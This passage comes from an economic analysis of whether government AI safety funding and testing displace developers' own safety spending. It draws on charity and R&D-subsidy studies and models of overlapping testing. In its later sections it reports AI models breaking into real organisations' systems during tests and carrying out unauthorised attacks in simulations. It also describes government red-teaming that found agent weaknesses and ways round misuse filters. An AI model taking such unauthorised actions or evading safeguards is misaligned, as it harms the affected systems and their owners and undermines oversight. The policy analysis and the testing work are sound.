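A much larger estimate came from tax returns. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, most of them in human services, housing and community work. A plain comparison showed donations rising very slightly, by 2.5 cents, with each dollar of grants. But this comparison is misleading, because a hurricane or a rise in homelessness can increase grants and donations at the same time. The economists therefore looked for differences in grants that had nothing to do with local need, and used the seniority of each state's members of Congress to find them. With this method, each $1,000 of grants reduced donations by $757 in their main estimate. (Their introduction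 gives $727.)

Most of this loss came from charities cutting their fundraising, not from donors reacting to the grant. Charities spent $141 less on fundraising for each $1,000 they received. Since a dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, this accounts for a loss of about $800. Had fundraising stayed the same, donors would have given about $40 more after the grant. The same economists' 2003 study also found that grants reduced fundraising, by $265 per $1,000 for arts organisations and $54 for social service organisations. Managers may welcome the chance to cut back because they dislike fundraising and because watchdogs mark down charities that spend a lot on it.

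The 76% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 134% implied by its standard error. Congressional seniority predicted grants only weakly, which can make this kind of estimate unreliable, though three versions of the method produced nearly the same result. The figure fell to 55% without crime and legal charities and rose to 126% when environmental charities were included. The finding that reduced fundraising explains most of the offset was more stable, with a share of at least 72% in every variation. However, Andreoni and Payne left out charities that reported no fundraising, so their result describes organisations that had fundraising to cut.

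By contrast, a British study found that grants did not displace charities' other income, and that medium-sized charities even gained a little. The study, described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, covered 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. It compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision. Grants were not awarded at random, but the researchers showed that winning was unrelated to earlier trends in the charities' incomes.

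### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Part of the gap between the estimates is an artefact, because if government and donors respond to the same needs, a simple comparison makes public money look as though it attracts gifts. Correcting for this moved Andreoni and Payne's estimate from a slight rise in donations to a 76% fall, so the meta-analysis average of $0.06 probably understates crowding out to the extent that it includes uncorrected studies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the lottery study also addressed this problem and still found no offset.

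Students in an experiment also see the government's contribution on the page, whereas de Wit and colleagues note that real donors know very little about how much public money a charity gets. People can't respond to a grant they don't know about. IZA World of Labor describes an American study which found that state lotteries that paid for education reduced education-related donations by 8%. Part of this reduction came from states that advertised where the lottery money went.

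An experiment also has very few givers and leaves out much of what makes people give elsewhere, including social pressure, habit and a charity's own appeals. De Wit and colleagues suggest that small groups and a conspicuous tax make crowding out stronger. The formula for the private return also predicts this for small groups, because each giver has more influence on the total. The lack of fundraisers has the opposite effect, making experiments understate crowding out. If Andreoni and Payne are right, experiments miss the main way that grants displaced donations to the charities those two researchers studied.

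The two averages measure different things. The $0.64 comes from informed people in small groups who usually pay the tax themselves. The $0.06 combines the responses of donors who notice little with changes in the charities' own behaviour, and the studies behind it vary widely in quality. De Wit and colleagues conclude that looking for a single crowding-out effect is not very useful, and the evidence supports them.

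### What carries over to developers

Developers resemble the students more than the donors in some respects. There are few of them, and a company whose model a government institute is about to test knows about the institute. Inattention probably explains some of the low offsets in charity, but it would not protect private spending here. A developer also sets its safety budget using accounts, forecasts and staff who study what others are doing, so it can work out better than a household which of its efforts have become redundant.

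Other differences point to a smaller offset. Developers pay no visible tax for the institutes, so they have no reason to cut safety spending because they feel poorer. A company that answers to shareholders may also spend very little on safety for the public's sake. If most of its safety spending earns a private return that the government cannot supply, a public programme can displace little of it. The size of that return depends on customers, competitors and the law.

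A company can't feel warm glow, but the people who run it may. Founders who see safety as part of their purpose might keep funding research that would make more financial sense to leave to the state, while an investor or finance director might want to cut that funding. The charity studies can't show who would prevail, because a household giving to public radio has no investors or finance director.

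Andreoni and Payne's result may have a parallel inside a company. In their data, donations fell because the charity stopped asking for them, though its donors were as willing to give as before. A developer's safety team must also request its budget and computing power, in competition with teams that train and sell models. If a government institute takes over some of the testing, the safety team may ask for less or find it harder to argue that its request is urgent. The company's leaders could then reduce safety spending without paying attention to public budgets or deciding that public work was a substitute. This is speculation, as nobody appears to have studied it.

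For these reasons, neither charity average is a usable estimate for AI developers. Even in experiments designed to produce complete crowding out, the offset was usually incomplete, which is evidence against assuming the standard model's 98% offset. But the near-zero offset in field studies is weak evidence that companies would maintain their own tests for dangerous capabilities if the government also ran them, because these companies are few, well informed and able to see exactly what the government is doing.

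### Non-profit evaluators

Some organisations that test AI models are non-profits that depend on gifts. Governments can also give them grants, as AISI did for safety researchers more generally in its 2025 grant round. These non-profits resemble the charities in Andreoni and Payne's study much more than any developer does.

If the average from that study applied, an evaluator that received a public grant of £1m would spend £141,000 less on fundraising and lose £757,000 in donations, leaving it only £384,000 more to spend on its work. But the average probably doesn't apply directly. The charities in the study raised money through public appeals, and each dollar spent on appeals brought in several dollars of gifts. An evaluator is more likely to depend on a few foundations and wealthy donors. Writing to them costs little, so there is less fundraising to cut. These donors also read an applicant's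 accounts and ask who else is funding it, so they are more likely than ordinary donors to notice the grant and give less.

A government grant can reduce private giving to one evaluator without reducing it for the field as a whole. Andreoni and Payne point out that fundraising sometimes only moves gifts from one charity to another, and the same is true of crowding out. If a foundation has set aside a fixed sum for AI safety and a government grant fills one evaluator's budget, the foundation can support a different evaluator. The offset for the field is then much smaller than the offset for the grant recipient. The field's offset would be larger if the foundation moved the money to another cause, such as global health.

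A grant may also attract donors. Young organisations have little reputation, and donors have some reason to trust one whose work a government checked before funding it. De Wit and colleagues cite a study by Heutel in which public grants were associated with higher donations, especially to younger charities. They also report that donors may see business money as a sign of corporate influence, but that they view government money more favourably. This could matter to an evaluator that tests companies' products, since donors may doubt its independence if those companies fund it.

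De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of the government's direct spending. If this pattern held in AI, grants to independent evaluators would displace less private money than the same amount spent on a government's own tests. However, the meta-analysis covers donations to charities, not developers' budgets.

Andreoni and Payne argue that because charities' own choices caused the offset, governments could undo much of it by requiring grant recipients to keep up their fundraising or to match part of the grant with new donations. An evaluator, for example, could be required to keep applying to its existing donors. This would do little if a foundation had decided for itself that the evaluator no longer needed its money.

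## Research grants, developers' research budgets and scarce researchers

Governments have subsidised company research for decades, and economists have compared the spending of companies that won subsidies with the spending of companies that did not. This evidence is a better guide to AI developers than the charity studies, because it concerns budgets that managers set with profit in mind. But AISI's grants go to outside researchers rather than developers, so for AI safety, evidence on how companies respond to public research in universities matters at least as much as evidence on company subsidies.

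### How a grant displaces or adds

Suppose a developer is considering an alignment project that would cost £10m, and the government offers to pay half. If the developer values the project at £12m, it would have funded the project anyway. It takes the £5m and cuts its own spending from £10m to £5m, so total spending stays the same and the offset rate is 1. If the developer values the project at only £7m, it would have rejected the project at full price but accepts it at half price. It then spends £5m it would not otherwise have spent, and the offset rate is −1.

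A real programme funds a mixture of the two. Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, set out the accounting for a subsidy that covers a fixed share of a project's cost. Call that share s, and let p be the fraction of the grant money that goes to projects the company would have done anyway. For each £1 of project cost, the company saves s on those projects and adds 1 − s on the others. Averaging the two and dividing by the subsidy gives

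c = (p + s − 1) / s.

| Fraction of money going to projects that would have happened anyway (p) | Government pays half (s = 0.5) | Government pays everything (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Officials have some reason to choose projects that would have happened anyway. Lach argues that officials are under pressure not to waste public money, so they favour projects that are likely to succeed, which companies are usually willing to finance themselves. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, add that companies lobby hardest for subsidies to projects that promise them large profits.

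A grant may also change a developer's other projects. If the developer has only one team that can do the subsidised £10m project, it may have to shelve a £4m project of its own. Its spending then rises by £1m instead of £5m, and total safety spending by £6m instead of £10m. But if the grant pays for equipment or skills that make the next project cheaper, the developer may spend more on its other projects.

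Public research can also change the cost of private research, even if the company receives no money. Suppose a university spends £2m of public money on a method that cuts the cost of a developer's monitoring system from £8m to £5m. A developer that values the system at £6m will now build it, so private spending rises by £5m and the offset rate is −2.5. A developer that values it at £9m would have built it anyway and saves £3m, so the offset rate is 1.5. This is more than full crowding out, but the total cost to society of the same system falls from £8m to £7m.

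The effect of a grant also depends on how easily the company can raise money. David and colleagues describe a company that ranks its research projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than the cost of capital. A company that cannot borrow runs out of cash before that point, so it spends a grant on the next projects in the list and keeps spending its own money as before. A company that can raise unlimited capital at a constant cost funds the same projects with or without a grant, unless the award persuades investors to lend to it more cheaply. The leading AI developers are closer to the second case, so a general grant to them is a poor way to buy more research. A grant for a specific project that they would otherwise reject could still work.

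### What happened when companies received grants

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results from about 35 years of research, and 11 of them showed public money replacing private money on balance. This was true of nine of the 19 from studies of individual companies or their divisions, compared with two of the 14 from studies of whole industries and countries. They gave two reasons for treating the industry and country results with caution. When a promising technology appears, governments and companies both invest in it, which looks like crowding in. Public spending can also push up researchers' pay, so companies spend more without doing more research.

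The US Small Business Innovation Research programme makes federal agencies spend a small part of their research budgets on grants to small companies. Two studies of the programme reached opposite conclusions. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, pointed out that a simple comparison cannot show whether grants cause research or companies that do more research win more grants. He estimated both relationships together and found that the grants displaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. According to slides on the National Academies website, his data covered 367 winners and 90 rejected applicants between 1990 and 1992.

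In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used the Department of Energy's rankings of grant applicants between 1995 and 2013 to compare companies just above the cut-off for a grant with companies just below it, which should have been very similar otherwise. In the 2014 version, she reported that a first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, and that on average the grants did not crowd out private capital.

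The two studies measured different outcomes, and a company can attract venture capital without paying for a larger share of its own research. They also covered different companies. Lach describes the companies whose spending fell in Wallsten's study as young and publicly traded, so they could already raise money on the stock market. Howell found larger effects for companies that were short of cash. Both results fit the account in which a company works down a list of projects.

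The larger grants Howell studied were less successful. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, she reports that the second-stage grants, worth about $1m, had no measurable effect except a small rise in patents weighted by citations. Almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and she found signs that weaker companies were more likely to apply. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours public research spending, used her venture capital result to argue that winning a grant signals quality to investors, but Howell concluded that this signal probably does not explain the effect.

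Lach studied Israeli manufacturers in the 1990s. The government usually paid half the cost of a project, and a company whose project succeeded repaid the grant through royalties. In the working paper, each extra dollar of subsidy raised companies' own research spending by 41 cents in the long run, an offset rate of −0.41. If every grant had funded a project that would not otherwise have happened, the increase would have been a full dollar. By the formula above, about 30% of the money went to projects that would have happened anyway, assuming that companies left their other projects alone. Lach thinks that some companies closed or slowed unsubsidised projects.

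The version Lach (2002) published under the same title separates companies by size. Small companies spent 11 more shekels of their own for each shekel of subsidy. Large ones spent less than they otherwise would have, though that result was not statistically significant. The small-company figure is hard to take literally, because matching funds account for only one of the 11 shekels. The other ten would have to come from further projects that the grant made possible, or from differences between companies that the method missed. The contrast between small and large companies is more believable, because it agrees with Howell's finding about cash shortages.

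Dimos and Pugh's *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combined 52 company-level studies published since 2000. According to Becker's *The impact of policy support on firms’ innovation outcomes and business performance* (2019), it rejected crowding out but found no evidence of additionality, which in this literature usually means a rise in the company's own spending. The average offset rate was therefore roughly zero, but more than 40% of the estimates showed crowding out or no effect, according to Ugur and Trushin. Becker's own review suggests that the results vary partly with the size of the support, with moderate support stimulating private research and very generous support displacing it.

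Companies may respond differently to cuts in government research funding than to increases. David and colleagues describe interviews that Mansfield and Switzer held with research executives at 25 companies about work on energy technology. By the executives' own estimates, an extra dollar of government money was accompanied by 6 cents more company spending over two years, while a dollar less was accompanied by 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would not replace a public programme that closed. The evidence is thin, because it rests on executives' estimates in a different industry.

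A subsidy paid directly to a leading AI developer would probably reduce the developer's own spending, even though the average effect of subsidies was zero. Developers are large and raise capital easily, and subsidized companies of that kind tended to cut their own spending in both the Israeli and the American data. A grant to a new company that sells safety tools is more like the cases in which public money attracted private money.

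### What happened when universities received the money

The best evidence on public research outside companies comes from medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied how funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the United States, affected patenting by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012. They found that an extra $10m of NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

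Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's funding process to separate the effect of funding from the promise of a research area. Reviewers score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Some areas happen to have more applications just above the funding cutoff than just below it, so they receive a windfall that has little to do with their scientific promise. The study compared patenting across areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

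The study also accounted for crowding out. Counting only patents that cite NIH-funded research would have missed any private work that companies abandoned because the government was now doing it. The study therefore counted all company patents on related subjects, whether or not they cited NIH research, so the 2.7 patents are net of any displacement. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, and a study limited to the target disease would have missed them. Because the study measured patents rather than spending, it does not give an offset rate in dollars.

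David and colleagues report an earlier study by Toole, which found that a 1% rise in the stock of public basic research raised drug companies' research spending by about half a percent after six to eight years. A lag that long would make crowding in nearly useless in a field that changes as quickly as AI, though alignment results may spread faster than results in biology because they don't need clinical trials.

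A drug company builds on public science because it can patent and sell the drug that results. A developer has a similar reason to build on public research that makes its models more reliable, since customers will pay for reliability. It has much less reason to build on a theory of how to detect deception in models more capable than any now on sale. The NIH evidence therefore suggests that public funding would crowd in private spending mainly on alignment research that is close to a product. For other alignment research, developers may use public results without spending more themselves, which would still improve safety.

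### When researchers are scarce

Studies of company subsidies mostly measure spending, which can mislead when the people who do the work are scarce. Suppose that 500 people can do alignment research and that developers employ all of them at £200,000 each, for a total of £100m. The government then spends £20m a year hiring from the same group, and developers keep their budgets at £100m. If nobody else can learn the work, the same 500 people now share £120m. Pay rises to £240,000, the government employs 83 of them and developers keep 417. The offset rate is zero because developers spend as much as before, but the amount of alignment research has not increased.

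Crowding out is smaller if higher pay attracts new people to the field. If the number of researchers rose in proportion to pay, there would be about 548 of them, each paid about £219,000. Roughly half of the researchers on the public payroll would be new to the field, and the other half would have come from developers.

According to David and colleagues, Goolsbee's 1998 study of American data showed that increases in public research spending significantly raised the average pay of scientists and engineers. Goolsbee argued that much of the money was a windfall for people already doing research, and that the higher cost of their time crowded out private research.

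David and Hall worked out that public spending is more likely to add to private research if the government employs only a small share of researchers, if the supply of researchers responds readily to pay, if the money goes on grants rather than contracts, and if the value of private research falls only slowly as companies do more of it. Public alignment funding largely meets the conditions on government employment and grants. It is more doubtful that the supply of alignment researchers responds readily to pay, at least in the short run.

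There is some evidence that alignment researchers are scarce. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) lists a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills among the field's main obstacles. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, 53 did so, and all but one of them rated at least one area as both important and likely to make measurable progress with another $10m over two years. This suggests that new money could do more than raise pay, although people who work in a field have an interest in saying that it would use more money well. The ratings for individual areas often came from only three or four people.

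Public institutes hire from developers. AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute's technical staff includes senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it doesn't say how many. A developer with more money can replace such people by hiring from somewhere else. Even if it doesn't, the move helps safety if the person does more for it in government, for example by publishing results that a company would have kept private.

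No estimate appears to exist of how far public hiring has raised pay in AI safety, but the effect is probably small so far. Kratsios's point that companies pay better than the government suggests that competition among companies sets researchers' pay and that the government follows. If so, the scarcity of researchers limits the institutes more than the developers, and a larger public budget might leave posts unfilled instead of drawing people out of private research.

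Over a longer period, public money can increase the supply of researchers. David and colleagues note that university research grants also train graduate students, many of whom companies later hire. *Venture Capital Response to Government Funded Basic Science*, a 2025 study of a large American programme to map the human brain, found that the programme attracted more private investment into companies developing brain technology, probably in part because it expanded the supply of skilled academic researchers. A grant that brings a mathematician into alignment research adds someone whom developers were not employing for that work, and they may later benefit by hiring that person.

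AI systems that can do research could change which resource is scarce. If software agents can write code, run experiments and check results, a small team can do the work of a larger one, and the supply of research labour depends less on how many people have the right training. Public money would then have less effect on researchers' pay. Computing power would matter more, because both agents and experiments use it.

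A few million pounds of public spending on computing would hardly change its price, since developers buy so much more. But public research would depend on developers, because the best research agents are likely to be their products. A university that spent £4m of a £10m grant on access to these agents would send £4m of public money to developers as revenue. Developers can also use their newest models internally before anyone else has access to them, which would leave publicly funded researchers with weaker tools.

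Automation could also increase direct displacement. A developer may keep its own team on an alignment problem that a university is also studying if the result depends on one team's particular skills. If anyone could get the result by running the same agents, the developer would have less reason to fund the work itself.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest effort to fund outside research is the Alignment Project. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) announced it in July 2025 with more than £15m, grants of up to £1m each, and up to £5m of Amazon Web Services cloud credits. The first backers included Anthropic, Canadian public bodies and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI and Microsoft have since joined. AISI says that the first round awarded more than £27m to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. AISI does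 not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

The project probably displaces little of developers' in-house research. Its grants go to people in fields from computer science to cognitive science, many of whom would not otherwise work for a developer. Developers are unlikely to change their research budgets because of 60 academic projects, and even if they cut a pound for every pound awarded, the cut would total only £27m across the industry.

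It is harder to tell whether the companies' contributions are new money. Suppose a government puts £15m into a fund and companies add £10m, of which £6m would otherwise have gone to academics through the companies' own grants. The fund has £25m to spend, but total spending on alignment research has risen by only £19m. The true offset rate is −0.27, because only £4m of the private money is new. Counting all £10m as new would give −0.67.

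Moving money in this way can still be useful. A shared fund can save academics from applying to several companies separately, and a panel that includes outside experts may choose projects that a developer would have overlooked or found inconvenient. AISI's alignment team also offers to advise grant holders throughout their projects. These benefits improve the quality of spending, but showing that the fund attracts private money requires evidence of what each company would have given without it.

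Companies' grant records would be the most useful evidence. If a developer's outside grants fell by about as much as it gave to the fund, the contribution probably came out of those grants. If the grants kept growing as before, some of the contribution was probably new money. The same check is needed for philanthropic backers, since a foundation with a fixed AI safety budget must take the money from another safety grant.

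### The AI Biosecurity Lab and the price of credits

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced in October 2026, depends much more on companies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100m. OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support. At face value, the companies' contributions are worth up to £2 for every £1 of public money, the same ratio that DSIT claimed for public research in general.

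A credit lets a laboratory use a company's service without charge, and its face value is normally the price a customer would pay. The company's own cost depends on how busy its computers are. If it has spare capacity, the credit costs it mainly electricity and wear on machines it already owns. If its computers are full, serving the laboratory means turning away paying customers, so the cost is close to the full price. The cost is also lower if the laboratory leaves part of its allowance unused.

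The table applies some illustrative assumptions to the £200m, each added to the one before.

| Assumption | Companies' contribution | Offset rate for £100m of public money |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | £200m | −2 |
| The laboratory uses 60% of the credits | £120m | −1.2 |
| Supplying them costs 30% of the list price | £36m | −0.36 |
| Half of this would have been given anyway | £18m | −0.18 |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on details missing from a headline figure. The last row matters especially for OpenAI, because its contribution will come through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme. If the company would have given British scientists similar access under that programme anyway, part of the £100m is not a response to the public money.

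The offset rate describes how private effort changes, so it should count credits at what the company gives up to provide them. Their value to the laboratory is what it would have been willing to pay. If it would have bought £40m of model access with its own budget, credits save it £40m, and any use beyond that is worth less to it than the list price. A government that adds £200m of credits to £100m of cash is therefore adding amounts that measure different things. Technical support is different again, because the company's staff have limited time and it cannot sell the same hours twice.

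Very little of the laboratory's initial work counts as safety effort, since it will start with detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. That work could reduce the harm from an AI-assisted attack, which could also weaken a developer's motive to prevent one. A company that has paid for better vaccines might argue that its models need less strict filters on biology questions. Some researchers would welcome this, because the filters often block legitimate work. Nobody has shown that developers reason this way, but a study of displacement should look for changes in safeguards as well as in research spending.

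### Displacement as the aim

Some advocates of public alignment research want the government to take on part of the cost for developers. They argue that companies cannot use the money and chips they spend on safety to make their models more capable, so expecting them to do all the safety work gives them a reason to resent it and to oppose regulation. Public research would make progress on safety without slowing anybody down. On this view, the government intends some crowding out as a benefit to developers.

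Advocates sometimes add that developers can carry on with their own research, so that the public work is purely additional. Public funding can partly replace developers' spending and partly add to it, but the same pound cannot do both. A high offset rate is welcome if the government wants to relieve developers of spending and worrying if it wants more research, so it needs to state each programme's aim. The Alignment Project's stated purpose is to add research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, justified it at the launch by calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

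Relieving developers of research costs is easiest to defend when every developer needs the research and none can keep it to itself. If three companies each pay £10m to solve the same problem in secret, one public project costing £10m can replace all three. The offset rate is 3, and total spending falls by £20m, but all three companies still have the solution. Developers with smaller safety budgets, whose models might otherwise lack it, benefit too. Public funding also reduces the disadvantage a careful developer faces when it pays for expensive safety research and a careless rival does not.

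The case for government funding of alignment research is weaker where developers spend the savings on more capable models, since taxpayers then pay indirectly for part of the race to build them. A developer that can raise capital easily will train the model it wants with or without that funding, so the funding would mostly raise its profits. It would speed up training more at a developer short of cash or computing power, where safety and training teams compete for the same machines.

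Relieving developers of safety research can also go too far if it leaves them unable to use publicly funded results. Security is hard to add to finished software, and the same may be true of safety in models that need particular training to behave well. Somebody inside the company has to understand a new alignment method, adapt it to the company's models and persuade colleagues to use it. Economists call this ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and companies usually build it by doing their own research. A developer that closed its alignment team because universities had taken over the subject might save money for a year or two but then have nobody who could put the universities' results into practice.

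## Government testing and developers' own testing

Of developers' safety work, testing for dangerous capabilities is probably the most likely to be crowded out. A government test can immediately replace a specific test that a developer would otherwise run, while a university's alignment research can only reduce the research a developer needs to do, often years later.

### What a free outside test does to the value of an inside one

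Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault with probability 0.2, and a fault that reaches users costs the developer 100 in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. The developer's own test finds 80% of such faults before release, when they are cheap to fix. The test saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 on average, so it is worth running if it costs less than 16.

Now suppose a government institute also tests the model, at no cost to the developer, and finds half of all faults. The British Prime Minister made a similar offer in November 2026, when companies were offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Assume for the moment that the two tests are independent, so the institute is equally likely to find a fault whether the developer caught it or missed it. The institute would then find half of the faults that the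 developer's test catches even without that test, so the value of the developer's test falls to 8.

If the developer's test costs 5, the developer keeps it, and the chance that a fault reaches users falls from 4% to 2%. If the test costs 10, the developer drops it, leaving only the institute's weaker test, and the chance rises from 4% to 10%. A competent, free public test can therefore leave users in more danger than no public test, and in this example it does whenever the developer's test costs between 8 and 16.

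A developer can also spend less on a test without dropping it. Suppose it misses a share e^(−x/5) of faults when it spends x on testing, so that each extra unit of spending finds fewer new faults. Without the institute, it would spend 6.9 and miss a quarter of the faults. Once the institute finds half of all faults, the developer spends only 3.5 and misses half. The institute catches half of the faults the developer misses, so a quarter still reach users. The public test lowers the developer's spending but leaves users no safer, the same complete offset as in the standard model.

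The example so far assumes that the developer loses nothing when the institute finds a fault. If it instead loses K, which might come from a delayed launch, an unflattering public report or closer attention from regulators, its own test has a second benefit, because it can fix faults before the institute sees them. The test avoids this loss with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, so its value becomes 8 + 0.08K. That is more than 16 only if K is more than 100. The public test therefore makes private testing more valuable only if the developer would rather let a fault reach users than have the institute find it.

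A smaller K still helps when the developer can vary its spending. If K is 50, the developer cuts its spending on testing by a fifth, to 5.5, but the public test now improves safety. A sixth of faults reach users instead of a quarter.

The British and American institutes test models only with the developer's agreement, which limits how large K can be. A developer that already runs its own test expects to lose 4 from faults that slip through. If it accepts the institute's test, it expects to lose 2 + 0.02K, which is less than 4 only if K is below 100. On these assumptions, a developer agrees to a government test only when that test makes its own testing less valuable.

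An institute can avoid this problem by offering developers something besides test results. If taking part is worth 1 to the developer, perhaps because it improves the company's standing with the government, the developer will accept a K of up to 150. A government can also make testing compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November 2026 for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, WPXI reported.

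K was probably small in the institutes' early years. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models and had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes more. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

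Delay may hurt a developer more than bad publicity. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google told customers it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process while it gradually widened access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. If a finding held up a launch by several weeks, rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei called a six-week delay in training a new model "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

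K, the developer's loss from a critical government report, is also more likely to exceed its loss from releasing a fault when the victims are not its customers. If a model helps a stranger commit a crime, for example, the developer may lose far less than the public does, so a critical report could easily hurt the company more than the crime. Public testing is therefore most likely to raise private effort on the faults that developers otherwise have the least reason to look for.

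### Tests that find the same faults

The developer's and the institute's tests may not be independent. If the developer finds 80% of faults and the institute finds 50%, the share that both find could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The more the tests overlap, the more of the developer's work the institute duplicates.

| Share of all faults that both tests find | Value of the developer's test if K = 0 | Value if K = 150 | Chance that a fault reaches users if both tests run |
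|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (least possible) | 10 | 19 | 0% |
| 40% (independent tests) | 8 | 20 | 2% |
| 50% (most possible) | 6 | 21 | 4% |

In the last row, the institute finds only faults that the developer would have found itself. The public test adds nothing as long as the developer keeps testing, since the developer's test alone also leaves a 4% chance. But if K is zero, this public test weakens the developer's reason to continue the most. If the institute instead looks for a kind of fault that the developer never tests for, the value of the developer's test stays at 16 and all of the institute's findings are additional.

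Governments can reduce the overlap by using knowledge that developers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker would think. A developer cannot hire people to run a test based on classified intelligence about a hostile state's plans, so a government test of this kind displaces no private testing. It may even increase private effort if the government can tell the developer which threat to prepare for.

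In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, partly because federal experts have access to classified systems. He also supported independent audits and strong security standards for companies, and he did not offer to reduce OpenAI's own testing. Still, a developer that wants the government to lead on testing could later find it easier to justify a smaller testing team of its own.

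### Free tools

Some public spending makes private testing cheaper. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to use. According to AISI, Inspect can be used to write prompts, let a model use tools, run long conversations and have one model grade another's answers. In 2026 the institute added optstop, a free program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing power where results are still uncertain.

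A developer whose own test costs 10 would drop it if an institute's testing of the same model reduced the value of that test to 8. If the institute also supplied free software that cut the cost to 6, the developer would keep the test.

If the developer would have run the test anyway, the tool only saves it money, as the university's cheaper monitoring method did in the earlier example. The largest developers can afford to write their own software, so the tools probably matter more to small companies and academics. There appears to be no public estimate of how much extra testing Inspect has made possible.

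If an institute and a developer use the same framework and the same published test questions, a flaw in the framework or the questions can make both miss the same fault. Their tests then overlap more, so a second test reassures people more than it should.

### Checkers who rely on each other

The model assumes that a developer's managers weigh costs and benefits. Testing can also weaken without any such decision, because people who share a job may each leave part of it to the others. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, in part because each group relaxes when it knows that another is on duty. For example, if two checkers relax and each find only 50% of faults, they would together find 75% if their checks were independent, which is less than one careful checker who finds 80%.

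Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests run with Irregular, a private security company. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly.

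A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". So its own oversight was weakest where an outsider was running the test. This is one case, involving a contractor rather than a government, and a misunderstanding does not prove that anyone reduced their effort. But a government institute that runs tests on its own computers creates the same division of responsibility.

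### The comparison with bank stress tests

The closest comparison outside AI is bank stress testing, in which a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. US regulators publish the results for individual banks. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, argued that publishing results has a drawback as well as benefits, because traders have less reason to study banks themselves if they expect official results soon. Share prices then carry less independent information, which weakens the pressure that investors put on risky banks and leaves supervisors with less to learn from the market.

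In AI, this argument applies mostly to people outside the developers. Customers, insurers, journalists and private evaluators might check models less if a government institute published results for every major one. The offset rate doesn't count their checking, but developers could still react to the decline, since a company that expects fewer awkward questions from customers has less reason to prepare answers.

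Until recently few people could profit from studying the safety of one developer's models. That changed for Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors now have some reason to pay for their own analysis. American regulators use stress tests to set how much capital a large bank must hold, so the results have serious consequences and a bank has strong reasons to test itself first. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over AI developers.

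### What the institutes' tests have added

The most detailed accounts date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the institutes on the same day. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's experts at first thought an attacker could not use them, then found a way by combining them with a different kind of attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The product was already on sale, so OpenAI's own testing had missed the weaknesses.

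From May 2025, AISI tried to get round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened the system after each round. OpenAI also changed its product, its enforcement and its training of filters in response to more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. At Anthropic, both institutes tested several versions of the filters that block attempts to misuse Claude. One general method of evading the filters led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard instead of patching the single weakness.

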